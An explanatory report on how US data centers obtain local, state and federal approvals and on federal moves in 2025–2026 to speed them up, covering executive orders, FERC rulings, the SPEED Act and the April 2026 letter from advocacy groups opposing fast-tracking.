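# The April 2026 letter to Congress against fast-tracking data center approvals, and what Congress did next

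## How a data center gets approved in the United States

On 29 April 2026, nearly 120 environmental, community and labor groups wrote to the four party leaders of the US Congress, asking them to reject any bill that would speed up the approval of data centers. Congress later passed a broad permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. Permitting means getting the government approvals a project needs before construction. For a data center, most of those approvals come from a town, county or state. The federal government is involved only at particular points in the process and only for some sites, and much of the dispute is about what those points are.

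### The facility

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computer servers, storage devices and network equipment. The industry calls the largest ones hyperscale. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026), by Congressional Research Service energy analysts Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, puts the threshold at 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, so a hyperscale data center can be smaller than a supermarket. Disputed projects are far bigger and often draw 100 megawatts or more. *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), also from the Congressional Research Service, cites Project Bolt in Pennsylvania, which could reportedly put 18 buildings on 700 acres at a cost of $15 billion.

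A data center needs land, a large power supply, cooling, and backup electricity for outages, which most sites get from generators, typically diesel. Computers use roughly half the electricity and cooling about 40 percent, according to Lawson and colleagues. Some cooling systems evaporate large volumes of water, while others use little water but more power. A campus that drew 500 megawatts continuously would consume about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year, a little over 2 percent of what all US data centers used in 2024. Backing up its full load with 2.5-megawatt diesel generators would require 200 of them.

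### Local, state and utility approvals

The first approval is usually local. Zoning rules determine what an owner may build on a parcel, and a developer building a data center on farmland often needs a rezoning or a conditional use permit. A planning commission holds a hearing, and in many places an elected council or county board then makes the final decision. In May 2026, the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, voted down a data center after more than three hours of heated opposition, KTNV reported in *Boulder City planning commission rejects AI data center proposal*. Besides zoning approval, developers need building, grading, noise and traffic permits.

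The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before they act on it. According to *Environmental Permitting for AI Data Centers* (Arensberg, McIntosh and Sandick, 2026), some states also have a "little NEPA" law, such as the California Environmental Quality Act. These laws put a similar duty on state and local agencies.

The next step is air pollution permitting, which state or local agencies mostly handle under the federal Clean Air Act. Before installing gas turbines or a bank of diesel engines, a developer may need a construction permit under a program called New Source Review. Its requirements depend on local air quality and on the site's "potential to emit", the most it could release within its physical and legal limits. In an area that meets the national air standards, a major source must install the best available pollution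 controls. In an area that violates them, it must meet a tighter limit and offset its new emissions with cuts elsewhere. A source below the major threshold needs only a minor permit, under rules that vary by state.

Developers therefore have a reason to stay under the threshold. A site whose generators could in theory exceed it can avoid the major-source process by accepting an enforceable cap, for instance on running hours. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers*, a law firm's note, calls such a site a "synthetic minor source". In November 2025, Virginia had over 660 data centers, more than any other state, and the Congressional Research Service found 184 New Source Review permits for data centers on the state regulator's list, the vast majority for diesel backup. The regulator had given only two data center projects a Title V permit, the operating permit that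 major sources must hold. These figures come from an industry that has bought its power from the grid, and an on-site gas plant that runs for most of the year is a different kind of source from a backup generator.

To get cooling water, the developer must acquire water rights or get a municipal system to agree to supply the site, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers*. A site that releases cooling water or polluted stormwater into a river also needs a discharge permit under the Clean Water Act, usually from the state.

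The local utility must also agree to serve the site. Its planners study whether the new demand would overload power plants or lines in the few hours of the year when electricity use peaks, generally on the hottest afternoons and coldest nights. If it would, the customer waits for new equipment, which typically takes several years longer to build than the data center. A campus of several hundred megawatts normally connects directly to the high-voltage transmission system. As of December 2025, no federal standard governed how utilities study such connections. State regulators approve the rates utilities charge their customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales.

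Some developers try to shorten the wait by generating electricity on site, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry count in which a quarter of planned data center capacity would rely on it. Only 2.2 percent of the announced on-site power was running by mid-2026.

### Federal permits

A project needs a federal permit when it affects something that federal law protects or the federal government owns. On private land, the usual example is a wetland. Filling wetlands, streams or other "waters of the United States" requires a permit under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, which the Army Corps of Engineers issues in most states. Many wet fields don't need this permit because the Supreme Court held in *Sackett v. EPA* (2023) that the act covers only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to protected waters.

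The Corps can review a project individually and issue an individual permit, or it can let the project use a nationwide permit, which approves a class of activities with minimal effects in advance. Nationwide Permit 39 covers commercial developments and, since its 2026 renewal, mentions data centers by name. It allows a loss of at most half an acre of protected waters, and the developer must notify the Corps before starting, according to Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications*. An individual permit is harder to get because the Corps may not issue one if a practicable alternative would do less damage to the water.

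Section 401 of the same act requires an applicant for a federal permit that may lead to a discharge into protected waters to first obtain certification that the discharge will meet water-quality requirements. The state, or a tribe that has taken on the role, can grant certification, attach conditions or refuse, and a refusal blocks the federal permit. If the state or tribe does not act within a reasonable time, a year at most, it can no longer block the permit or set conditions through Section 401. If a project needs no federal permit, Section 401 does not apply, though the state's own water laws still do.

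The Endangered Species Act also requires consultation only when a federal agency has a decision to make. Before an agency issues a permit or leases land, it must check whether its action may affect a listed species or its critical habitat. If harm looks likely, the agency consults the Fish and Wildlife Service, or the National Marine Fisheries Service for most marine species. The wildlife agency then gives an opinion on whether the action would jeopardize the species' survival, and it can call for changes to the project. Developers of private projects that need no federal decision must still obey the act's separate ban on killing or harming listed animals.

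A data center's energy equipment can require approval from other federal agencies. A new interstate gas pipeline needs a certificate from FERC, and a new reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But states have most of the authority over where power plants are built, so a gas plant beside the server halls does not need federal siting approval just because it is large.

### NEPA, step by step

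NEPA, in force since 1970, is a procedural law. It requires an agency to study a project's environmental effects but lets the agency approve the project even if they are harmful. The Supreme Court has said that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action."

The agency first decides whether it is considering a "major federal action." According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), an action qualifies only if the agency has discretion over the decision and some control over the outcome. A permit that officials are free to refuse commonly qualifies. Federal funding can also make a project qualify, but not if the amount is minimal or the agency has no control over how the recipient uses it. Air permits do not qualify, no matter who issues them, because Congress exempted Clean Air Act decisions from NEPA in 1974.

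If NEPA applies, the agency looks for a categorical exclusion, a class of actions it has already found normally have no significant environmental effect. Officials check for extraordinary circumstances at the site, and if none rules out the exclusion, they need no further study. They do not usually ask for public comment on a project that gets an exclusion. If no exclusion fits, the agency can check whether an existing review already covers the proposal, as shown in *The NEPA Process* (2026), the official flowchart from the White House Council on Environmental Quality.

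Otherwise, the agency conducts one of two kinds of new study. If it expects no significant effects, or cannot tell, it prepares an environmental assessment, which is limited to 75 pages and normally due within one year. The agency then either issues a "finding of no significant impact", which ends the NEPA process, or concludes that it must prepare a full environmental impact statement. The statement must compare the project with reasonable alternatives and describe its unavoidable harms. It is limited to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, and is due within two years, though agencies can extend that deadline.

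The public's main chance to comment comes with the full statement. The agency must invite comments when it announces the study, and agencies have typically also published a draft for comment. They sometimes invite comments on an assessment too. Officials generally respond to substantive comments but need not change the project in response. After a full statement, the agency states its choice in a record of decision. It can then grant the permit, grant it with conditions or refuse it, as far as the underlying law allows.

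The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) estimates that 95 percent or more of federal actions end in a categorical exclusion, about 4 percent in an environmental assessment, and 1 percent or less in a full environmental impact statement. Plaintiffs have challenged fewer than 1 percent in court. These figures cover over 100,000 actions a year, most of them small, so they are a poor guide to how likely a 500-megawatt data center campus is to need a full statement or face a lawsuit. Opponents sue over full statements more often than over the shorter reviews.

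Opponents can sue after the final decision. They normally do so under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging federal agencies, and argue that the review was "arbitrary and capricious". Before December 2026, they generally had six years to file, or two years for large projects in a federal coordination program called FAST-41. A judge who found a violation could send the study back for more work, cancel the approval, or, less often, order construction to stop.

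In May 2025, the Supreme Court made such cases harder to win with its ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which concerned a Utah railway that would carry crude oil. The justices held that the federal agency approving the line did not have to study the drilling and refining at either end. They also told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) describes the ruling as limiting both the analysis of separate but related projects and the scope of judicial review.

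### One campus on three sites

Suppose a developer wants to build the same 500-megawatt campus, with grid power, diesel backup and no federal money, on one of three sites. Under the rules in force before December 2026, the approvals would differ by site as follows.

| Approval | (a) Private farmland, no federal permit | (b) Private land with wetlands to fill | (c) Federal land |
|---|---|---|---|
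| Local zoning | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
| State air permit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Utility's agreement to serve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 404 permit and Section 401 certification | No | Yes | Only if the project fills protected waters |
| Endangered Species Act consultation | No | If the federally permitted work may affect a listed species | If the project may affect a listed species |
| NEPA | No | Yes, mainly for the fill | Yes, for the whole campus |

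For the campus on the farmland, the county decides the zoning, the state decides whether to permit the generators, and the utility decides whether to connect it to the grid. No federal official makes a decision about the campus, so NEPA does not apply, however much power or water it uses. The same is true of many private data centers. According to the Congressional Research Service, state and local governments typically decide where individual data centers can be built, and no federal requirement applies to every project.

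If the developer replaced grid power with gas turbines that needed a new interstate pipeline, FERC would have to review the pipeline under NEPA. After *Seven County*, FERC would have a strong argument for leaving the data center campus out of that review.

The wetland site is more complicated, and much depends on acreage. If the access road crosses a stream and fills a third of an acre, the developer could probably use Nationwide Permit 39. The Corps considers its NEPA duty met once it has issued a nationwide permit, so it would not write a new study for this campus. The state would still have its Section 401 power, which it can exercise either once for all users of the nationwide permit or case by case.

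If two of the server halls would stand on 12 acres of wetland, the developer needs an individual permit, which involves a public notice and a comment period. Most such permits require an environmental assessment, and few require a full environmental impact statement, according to the Army Corps of Engineers' *Procedures for Implementing NEPA; Processing of Department of the Army Permits* (2025).

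That assessment may cover only part of the campus. The Corps gives the example of an oil refinery on dry land whose owner wants to build a pier. The review must cover the pier and any parts of the refinery over which the Corps has enough control, responsibility and legal authority. The Corps' local district engineer decides what to include, based partly on how much of the project lies in protected waters and whether nearby parts of the facility on dry land affect the location and layout of the work in the water. On the campus, the review would almost certainly cover the two halls on the filled wetland. It might well exclude halls on dry ground a quarter of a mile away, along with the exhaust from their generators. If wetlands ran through the whole property, the engineer would have more reason to include all of it.

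NEPA review is broadest for projects on federal land. The developer cannot build the campus without a lease or right-of-way from the agency that manages the land, often the Bureau of Land Management, so the agency would have to consider the entire project. If the existing plan for the area does not allow a data center, officials may have to amend the plan first, which requires its own NEPA review and public participation. A campus of this size could well require a full environmental impact statement.

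A new environmental study is not certain, because the agency can use a categorical exclusion if one fits, or rely on an older study. The Bureau of Land Management relied on an older study when it approved a smaller data center near Boulder City in June 2026. According to *Bureau of Land Management Approves First-Ever AI Data Center on Public Lands* (2026), from the advocacy newsletter Our Public Lands and Waters, the Bureau used its review of an earlier solar project and took no public comment.

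Local government has the least say over a data center on federal land. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the data center boom, notes in its policy recommendations that public infrastructure on federal land is generally exempt from local zoning. The private operator must still follow state air rules, and the utility can make the campus wait for power.

### Must-pass bills

Congress can change any of the federal steps by statute. A standalone permitting bill needs floor time in both chambers, a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. Many bills with broad support don't get through this process before the two-year Congress ends.

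The alternative is to put the same provisions inside a must-pass bill, one that Congress is under strong pressure to pass, often by a fixed date. The standard examples are the bills that fund the government, the annual defense authorization and any increase in the federal debt limit. Leaders negotiate these packages and often allow few amendments. A member who dislikes one provision must then accept it or vote against the whole bill, and the president cannot veto individual provisions. A provision that stays in the bill is very likely to become law, and its opponents lose the separate debate and vote in which they might have stopped it. They can still try to get it removed during negotiations, so lobbying tends to concentrate on the leaders who decide what goes in.

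Congress has changed NEPA this way. The page limits and deadlines described above come from the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, whose main purpose was to suspend the debt limit. President Biden signed it on 3 June 2023, two days before the Treasury expected to run short of money to pay the government's bills. Members who opposed the NEPA amendments had to weigh them against a federal default. FAST-41 has a similar origin. It is named for Title 41 of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act, a 2015 highway funding law.

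## Federal efforts to speed up data centers, January 2025 to April 2026

In the fifteen months before the April letter, President Trump, the Supreme Court, several federal agencies and the House of Representatives took steps that could shorten federal approvals. Some steps concern data centers directly, while others concern the power plants, pipelines and transmission lines that supply them, which may need federal approval even when the data centers themselves do not.

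### The energy emergency

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The declaration, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), does not mention data centers, but it cites high demand for energy "to power the next generation of technology". E&E News' *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense* linked the declaration to the technology industry's need for electricity.

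In the declaration, Trump told agencies to find the emergency powers they already had and use them for energy projects. The declaration did not suspend any environmental law. Two of those powers affect permitting. The Army Corps of Engineers can process a Section 404 permit faster in an emergency. Under Endangered Species Act rules, an agency can consult the wildlife services informally at first and complete the formal consultation once the emergency is under control. Trump ordered agencies to use both procedures as fully as the law allows and to report every 30 days on the projects they had found. He also ordered the Endangered Species Act Committee, a group of senior officials who can exempt a project from the act's limits on federal approvals, to meet at least quarterly.

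These measures speed up only the power supply, and only from some sources. The order defines energy as oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, hydropower and critical minerals, which leaves out wind and solar. A developer filling a wetland for a gas plant could ask for emergency treatment, but would have trouble claiming it for the server halls next door, which consume electricity rather than produce it.

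Friends of the Earth published the April letter as *Protect Communities from Data Center Fast-Tracking in Permitting and Other Legislation* (2026). Its signatories accuse the administration of abusing the emergency "to derail renewable energy projects". The definition puts wind and solar developers behind gas and coal when agencies decide which applications to speed up, but it would not derail their projects by itself, because they can still use the ordinary process.

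### Seven County

The Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Utah oil railway case, on 29 May 2025. The justices voted 8–0 to reverse an appeals court ruling that had thrown out the railway's approval.

The Court let agencies leave separate projects out of a NEPA study. It also ruled that a gap in the study is not enough to cancel an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study. Three of the eight justices agreed with the outcome on narrower grounds. They reasoned that the federal board that approved the railway could leave out the harms of oil production because it had no power to reject the railway over them.

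The case was not about data centers, but the ruling applies to any NEPA review, including one of a data center campus or its power supply. When the Corps studies the wetland under two planned server halls, it can now more safely ignore the gas plant that a utility will build elsewhere to power them. FERC appears to be narrowing its pipeline reviews too. Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, write in *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation* that a June 2026 order on gas pipelines and storage may end FERC's study of cumulative effects, the combined impact of a project and others around it.

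### Executive Order 14318 and the Corps' nationwide permits

Trump signed an order specifically about data centers, Executive Order 14318, on 23 July 2025. The order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), replaced one that President Biden had signed in his last week in office. Biden had also wanted AI data centers on federal land, but had tied the plan to new clean power.

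Trump's order helps "qualifying projects". A data center must need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, such as training models or running them. Any facility that large qualifies automatically, because one of the order's four alternative tests is an added load of more than 100 megawatts. A project can also qualify if:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it protects national security; or
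- the secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

These other tests matter mainly for the second group of projects in the order, the infrastructure and equipment that data centers depend on. That group includes transmission lines, gas pipelines, gas turbines, coal and nuclear equipment, and factories that make computer chips. Wind and solar are again missing from the list. A pipeline company could therefore benefit from the order without building a data center.

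Trump gave agencies ten days to identify existing categorical exclusions under NEPA that could help qualifying projects, and told the Council on Environmental Quality to work with them on new ones. Agencies may rely on "any sufficient basis" to show that a type of action qualifies for an exclusion.

The order also tells agencies to presume that, if federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, they lack the degree of control over the project that would trigger NEPA. Under that presumption, $7 billion in federal loan guarantees for a $15 billion campus would not by itself lead to an environmental study. A court might disagree, since an executive order cannot change the statute. The presumption matters because the order also told the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements for qualifying projects. The AI Now Institute calls such support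 part of a bailout of the AI industry and argues that Congress, which controls federal spending, should attach conditions to it.

The order uses the FAST-41 program, whose council can post a qualifying project on a public website, the Permitting Dashboard, with a schedule for its federal reviews. The project starts as a "transparency project", which mainly means the public can follow its progress. The council is then supposed to move eligible projects quickly to full "covered project" status, which brings closer coordination among agencies and a shorter deadline for filing lawsuits.

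Most of these provisions do nothing for a campus on private farmland that needs no federal permit, but one could help. Trump told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to help speed up permitting on both private and federal land by changing its rules under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other laws. Because state air regulators work largely under federal rules, a looser rule could ease the approval of turbines and diesel generators almost anywhere. But the EPA has to propose such changes, take comments and defend the result in court.

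The order directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites on federal land and allows the Defense Department to lease land on military bases. The Energy Department had already named 16 possible sites in April 2025. After officials choose sites, agencies are to consult the wildlife services once about common construction activities over the next ten years, so that each developer does not have to wait for a separate consultation on routine work.

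Trump also gave the Army 180 days to decide whether qualifying projects needed their own nationwide permit for filling wetlands and streams. When the Army Corps of Engineers renewed its nationwide permits in 2026, it added data centers by name to Nationwide Permit 39. This change applies to data centers themselves, but it is small because commercial buildings could already use the permit and the half-acre limit still applies.

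In December 2025, Trump also signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a national AI framework to override some state laws. According to the AI Now Institute, the administration recommends that Congress include "generally applicable permitting reforms" for data center infrastructure. Such reforms would move the dispute from federal permits to the state and local decisions that govern most sites.

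### The Energy Department's directive to FERC

Data centers need power connections as well as environmental permits. On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider a rule that would speed up the connection of large loads to the interstate transmission system. FERC says the proposal generally covers customers that need more than 20 megawatts, a far lower threshold than the one in Executive Order 14318. It would include factories as well as data centers.

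Wright used Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose a rule to FERC and set a deadline for a decision. He set the deadline at 30 April 2026. *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (2025), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes this power as seldom used. Because FERC is independent, Wright could require it to act on his proposal but could not dictate the outcome.

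The main legal question was whether FERC had the authority to adopt such a rule. A large data center buys its power at retail, which states regulate, but often connects directly to the interstate transmission system, which FERC regulates. McGuireWoods' *FERC Establishes Proceeding to Consider DOE Directive on Large Load Transmission Interconnection* (2025) quotes Wright's concession that FERC "has not exerted jurisdiction over load interconnections". He argued that it could do so now. According to Mondaq's *DOE Directs FERC to Take Action on Large Load Interconnection*, the department argued in part that these connections directly affect wholesale rates. The department also maintained that states would keep their authority over retail sales and over where data centers are built.

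The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents state regulators, objected to the directive, and the signatories of the April letter cite its objection. Commissions that set retail rates have an interest in the matter because, if FERC set the terms on which a data center connects, a state could lose influence over when a new customer gets power and who pays for the equipment.

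FERC did not adopt a national rule by Wright's deadline. Instead, it dealt individually with grid operators, the organizations that run the transmission system across large regions. In December 2025, it ordered the largest of them, PJM Interconnection, to write clear rules for "co-located" load. FERC (2026) defines this as a customer that connects physically to a power plant's facilities, on the plant's side of its connection to the grid. A data center connected this way to a nuclear plant, for example, might draw little from the wider grid for most of the year but want full backup when the plant shuts down, so the grid operator has to decide how much grid service to reserve and charge for. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) describes three new transmission services that resulted from the order.

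In January 2026, FERC approved a plan from the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. FERC describes the plan as a way to connect large loads and their associated new power plants more quickly while protecting consumers. The signatories also object to this approval. On 16 April 2026, FERC cited these decisions in its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) and promised to act on Wright's proposal by June.

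FERC acted on 18 June 2026, seven weeks after the letter. It opened a separate case against each of the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction instead of issuing one national rule. Its preliminary finding was that the operators' terms of service appeared "unjust and unreasonable" because they did not adequately address large loads. Each operator had 60 days to defend its terms or propose new ones. As Gulstone and colleagues explain, the operators had to address faster studies, on-site power, service for customers that can cut their demand, and ways to keep the costs of data centers from shifting to other customers. FERC left core questions about retail service to the states.

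Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that these orders stopped short of what the administration wanted. FERC left open the possibility of going further. Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators did not produce theirs, and that he called this "a statement of duty".

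State authority was at issue again in October, when FERC rejected most of a PJM plan for large loads. PJM wanted to be able to cut power to large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC found that this intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On 16 November the major grid operators filed new proposals. PJM now wants to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

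The proceeding deals only with power supply. A developer with a faster grid connection still needs zoning approval, an air permit and cooling water. But a faster connection can affect the opening date more than a faster environmental study, particularly for a campus on private land where no federal study is needed.

### The SPEED Act

Only Congress can rewrite the statutes that executive orders and court rulings work within. Its most important attempt before the letter was H.R. 4776, the Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act, or SPEED Act. Bruce Westerman, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Natural Resources Committee, sponsored the bill, and Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat, co-sponsored it. The text that passed the House, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SPEED Act* (2025), would have amended NEPA for all kinds of projects and does not mention data centers.

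First, the bill would let agencies consider only effects that the immediate project directly causes, and not effects that are speculative, "separate in time or place", or the result of other projects. The Congressional Western Caucus, a group of House members who support the bill, wrote in its *SPEED Act Highlights* that this would put *Seven County* into law. The bill goes further than the ruling in one respect, because the Court held that agencies do not have to study separate projects, while the bill would forbid them to do so. An agency studying a data center's wetland permit could therefore lose the option of counting emissions from a new gas plant.

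Several other provisions would have avoided or shortened the study itself:

- An agency could skip its own NEPA review if it decided that a state or tribal review, or compliance with another law, served the same purpose.
- Federal funding alone could not trigger NEPA.
- Agencies would not have to consider research that came out after the developer applied.
- An agency would have 60 days to check an application, another 60 to decide what kind of review it needed, and 30 days after finishing a study to make its final decision. It could extend a deadline only if the developer agreed.

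The bill would have changed lawsuits even more. Opponents would have had 150 days to sue under NEPA instead of the usual six years. If an agency had taken comments on a study, only people who had raised an issue in a detailed, timely comment could sue over that issue. They would also have to show direct harm. If they won, the judge could only send the decision back to the agency, which would have at most 180 days to fix the error. The approval would remain in effect, so construction could continue.

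Under the bill, if neighbors of the campus on 12 acres of wetland proved that the Corps had ignored flooding downstream, the judge could not use NEPA to stop the developer from filling the wetland while the Corps redid its study. The data halls might be built before the Corps finished. Supporters worry that an error in one chapter of a study can halt a sound project for years. Daly (2025) of the Associated Press described the bill as an answer to reviews that now take five years or more.

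The SPEED Act would have sped up data centers that needed a federal decision. It would have helped the power supply for data centers at least as much, because pipelines and large transmission lines are more likely to need federal approval. It would have had no direct effect on data centers that needed no federal decision.

The House passed the bill on 18 December 2025 by 221 votes to 196. Eleven Democrats voted for it, and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania was the only Republican to vote against it (Brugger and Davidson, 2025, *House approves permitting bill after tumultuous week*). Members had rejected three amendments that would have further narrowed NEPA or access to the courts (House Democratic Whip, 2025, *H.R. 4776*). One, which failed 205–220, would have barred lawsuits based on purely emotional, aesthetic or recreational harm.

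Under the original bill, agencies could not take back a permit from any kind of developer except for specific reasons, such as fraud or a serious new danger. This protection appealed to renewable energy companies, whose permits the administration had been reopening. To win over opponents of offshore wind, House leaders made a late change that removed the protection for cases agencies had already reopened since 20 January 2025. The American Clean Power Association, an industry group, then withdrew its support. Its chief executive, Jason Grumet, argued that the change "fundamentally eviscerated the whole point of the legislation". Westerman and Golden defended the change as the only way to get the bill to the Senate, where they expected more changes.

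The Senate did not take up the House text before the letter. Republicans needed Democratic votes to reach 60, and Democrats doubted that the administration would apply a new law fairly to wind and solar. On 22 December, four days after the House vote, the administration halted five offshore wind farms under construction, citing national security and radar interference. Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees, broke off talks the same day. In the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Trump’s Assault on Wind Energy Leaves Permitting Reform Dead in the Water* (2025), they wrote that "there was a deal to be had" but that the administration had destroyed the trust a deal required. Axios' *Democrats* (2025) reported that even before the halt, many observers expected any final law to differ from the SPEED Act.

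Federal courts later allowed all five wind farms to resume construction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Permitting reform stalled in the Senate*. Heinrich and Whitehouse reopened the talks on 6 March 2026, citing progress on solar permits. They made continued approvals a condition of the talks and warned in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich and Whitehouse Joint Statement on Permitting Reform* that they would no longer be willing to negotiate if there was "further mischief".

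### The Protect American AI Act

The senators were still negotiating over projects in general when Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced a bill for data centers alone on Tuesday, 24 March 2026. The House Judiciary Committee scheduled a markup of the bill, H.R. 8037, the Protect American AI Act, for that Thursday. At a markup, committee members amend a bill and vote on it.

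The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect American AI Act of 2026* (2026) covered data centers and anything a company builds or operates primarily to support one, so it could also have protected a dedicated gas plant. The bill defined a data center as any facility that mainly contains equipment to process, store or transmit digital information. Unlike Executive Order 14318, it set no minimum size and required no connection with AI.

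The main purpose of H.R. 8037 was to keep permits valid during and after lawsuits. A court that found an environmental review unlawful could have sent the matter back to the responsible federal agency but could not have canceled the permit. The SPEED Act would have set a similar limit under NEPA, and H.R. 8037 would have extended it to reviews under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act, the Natural Gas Act and parts of an 1899 law on navigable waters. The bill gave agencies no deadline for fixing a faulty review. Opponents would have had 90 days to challenge a federal permit and would have had to go straight to a federal appeals court. They could still have sued a data center for violating its permit.

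The environmental law group Earthjustice organized the opposition. According to its *How We Rallied a Big Coalition*, more than 130 organizations signed a letter in less than 24 hours, and the committee pulled the bill hours after receiving the letter. Earthjustice says the bill "would have exempted data centers" from key environmental laws. That overstates the text, since developers would still have needed every permit and agencies would still have had to conduct every review. Earthjustice's lawyer Brielle Green made a stronger point about enforcement when she called the bill "an open door to violating the law and getting away with it", because a developer could keep an unlawfully issued permit while the agency corrected its work.

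It is less clear that the coalition stopped the bill. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican on the committee, announced that he would vote no "because no industry deserves special treatment under the law", and later said he was not the only Republican uncomfortable with it. Baumgartner blamed logistics, according to *Republicans split on how to legislate on data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026). A source told the Washington Examiner that the reasons were procedural (*Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*, 2026). The timing fits Earthjustice's account and a shortage of Republican votes equally well. The committee had not abandoned the bill, and a person familiar with the matter told Portuondo and Davidson that members might soon return to it.

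A week before the canceled vote, Trump urged Congress to pass legislation on AI and data centers, including a requirement that technology companies pay for their own power. But Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was unsure whether a federal law was necessary, and Bob Latta, who chairs its energy subcommittee, had no immediate plans for one.

The Senate permitting talks had better prospects. *Vibes high on permitting reform negotiations* (Brugger, 2026) reported on 14 April, two weeks before the letter, that Whitehouse expected to have a bill ready for the public by summer and was aiming for an August deadline. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the environment committee, described the effort as "all hands on deck".

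## The letter of 29 April 2026 and the groups behind it

In the months before the April letter, some of the same groups had gone much further and asked Congress to halt all new data centers. Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group, called for a halt in October 2025 and was probably the first national organization to do so, according to its *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). Other groups were trying to protect existing rules. On 30 October, more than 200 organizations asked the leaders of both parties to oppose any policy that would weaken or override federal or state regulation of AI, including data centers, in the letter *No exemptions or erosions of federal or state regulation of AI* (Friends of the Earth, 2025).

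### The December letter and the Sanders bill

On 8 December 2025, more than 230 groups signed Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), a short letter to Congress. They wanted a moratorium on the approval and construction of new data centers "until adequate regulations can be enacted". They cited electricity and water use, climate pollution, rising power prices and the jobs that AI might eliminate.

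The signatories did not define adequate regulations. In *Environmental groups call for a moratorium on data center construction*, Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch suggested to NPR's Brady that Congress could give FERC more oversight, regulate the use of cooling water, or make data center construction subject to existing federal environmental laws. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied that a halt would endanger essential digital infrastructure and American competitiveness. Jones's group had earlier campaigned unsuccessfully for a national ban on fracking.

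Jones expected a moratorium bill soon, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced one on 25 March 2026. He announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is narrower than the December request in that it covers only AI data centers, but it defines them broadly. The definition includes any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale" and any site above 20 megawatts that has very power-dense server racks or liquid-cooled hardware.

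The bill would stop work already in progress as well as new projects, and it would also stop upgrades. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics;
- new data centers do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
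- affected communities can reject a data center;
- data centers receive no government subsidies and create union jobs.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The bill has no expiration date, so the moratorium would stay in place if Congress deadlocked. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders presented the bill as a way to slow AI development itself, which is a different aim from protecting a data center's neighbors.

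Food & Water Watch endorsed the bill the same day. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the Data Center Coalition objected that it would limit internet capacity and slow critical services. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) noted on the day the bill was introduced that it had little chance of passing either chamber. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee and had taken no further action by late August. Ocasio-Cortez did not introduce the House version until 24 June, with nine cosponsors.

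### The veto in Maine

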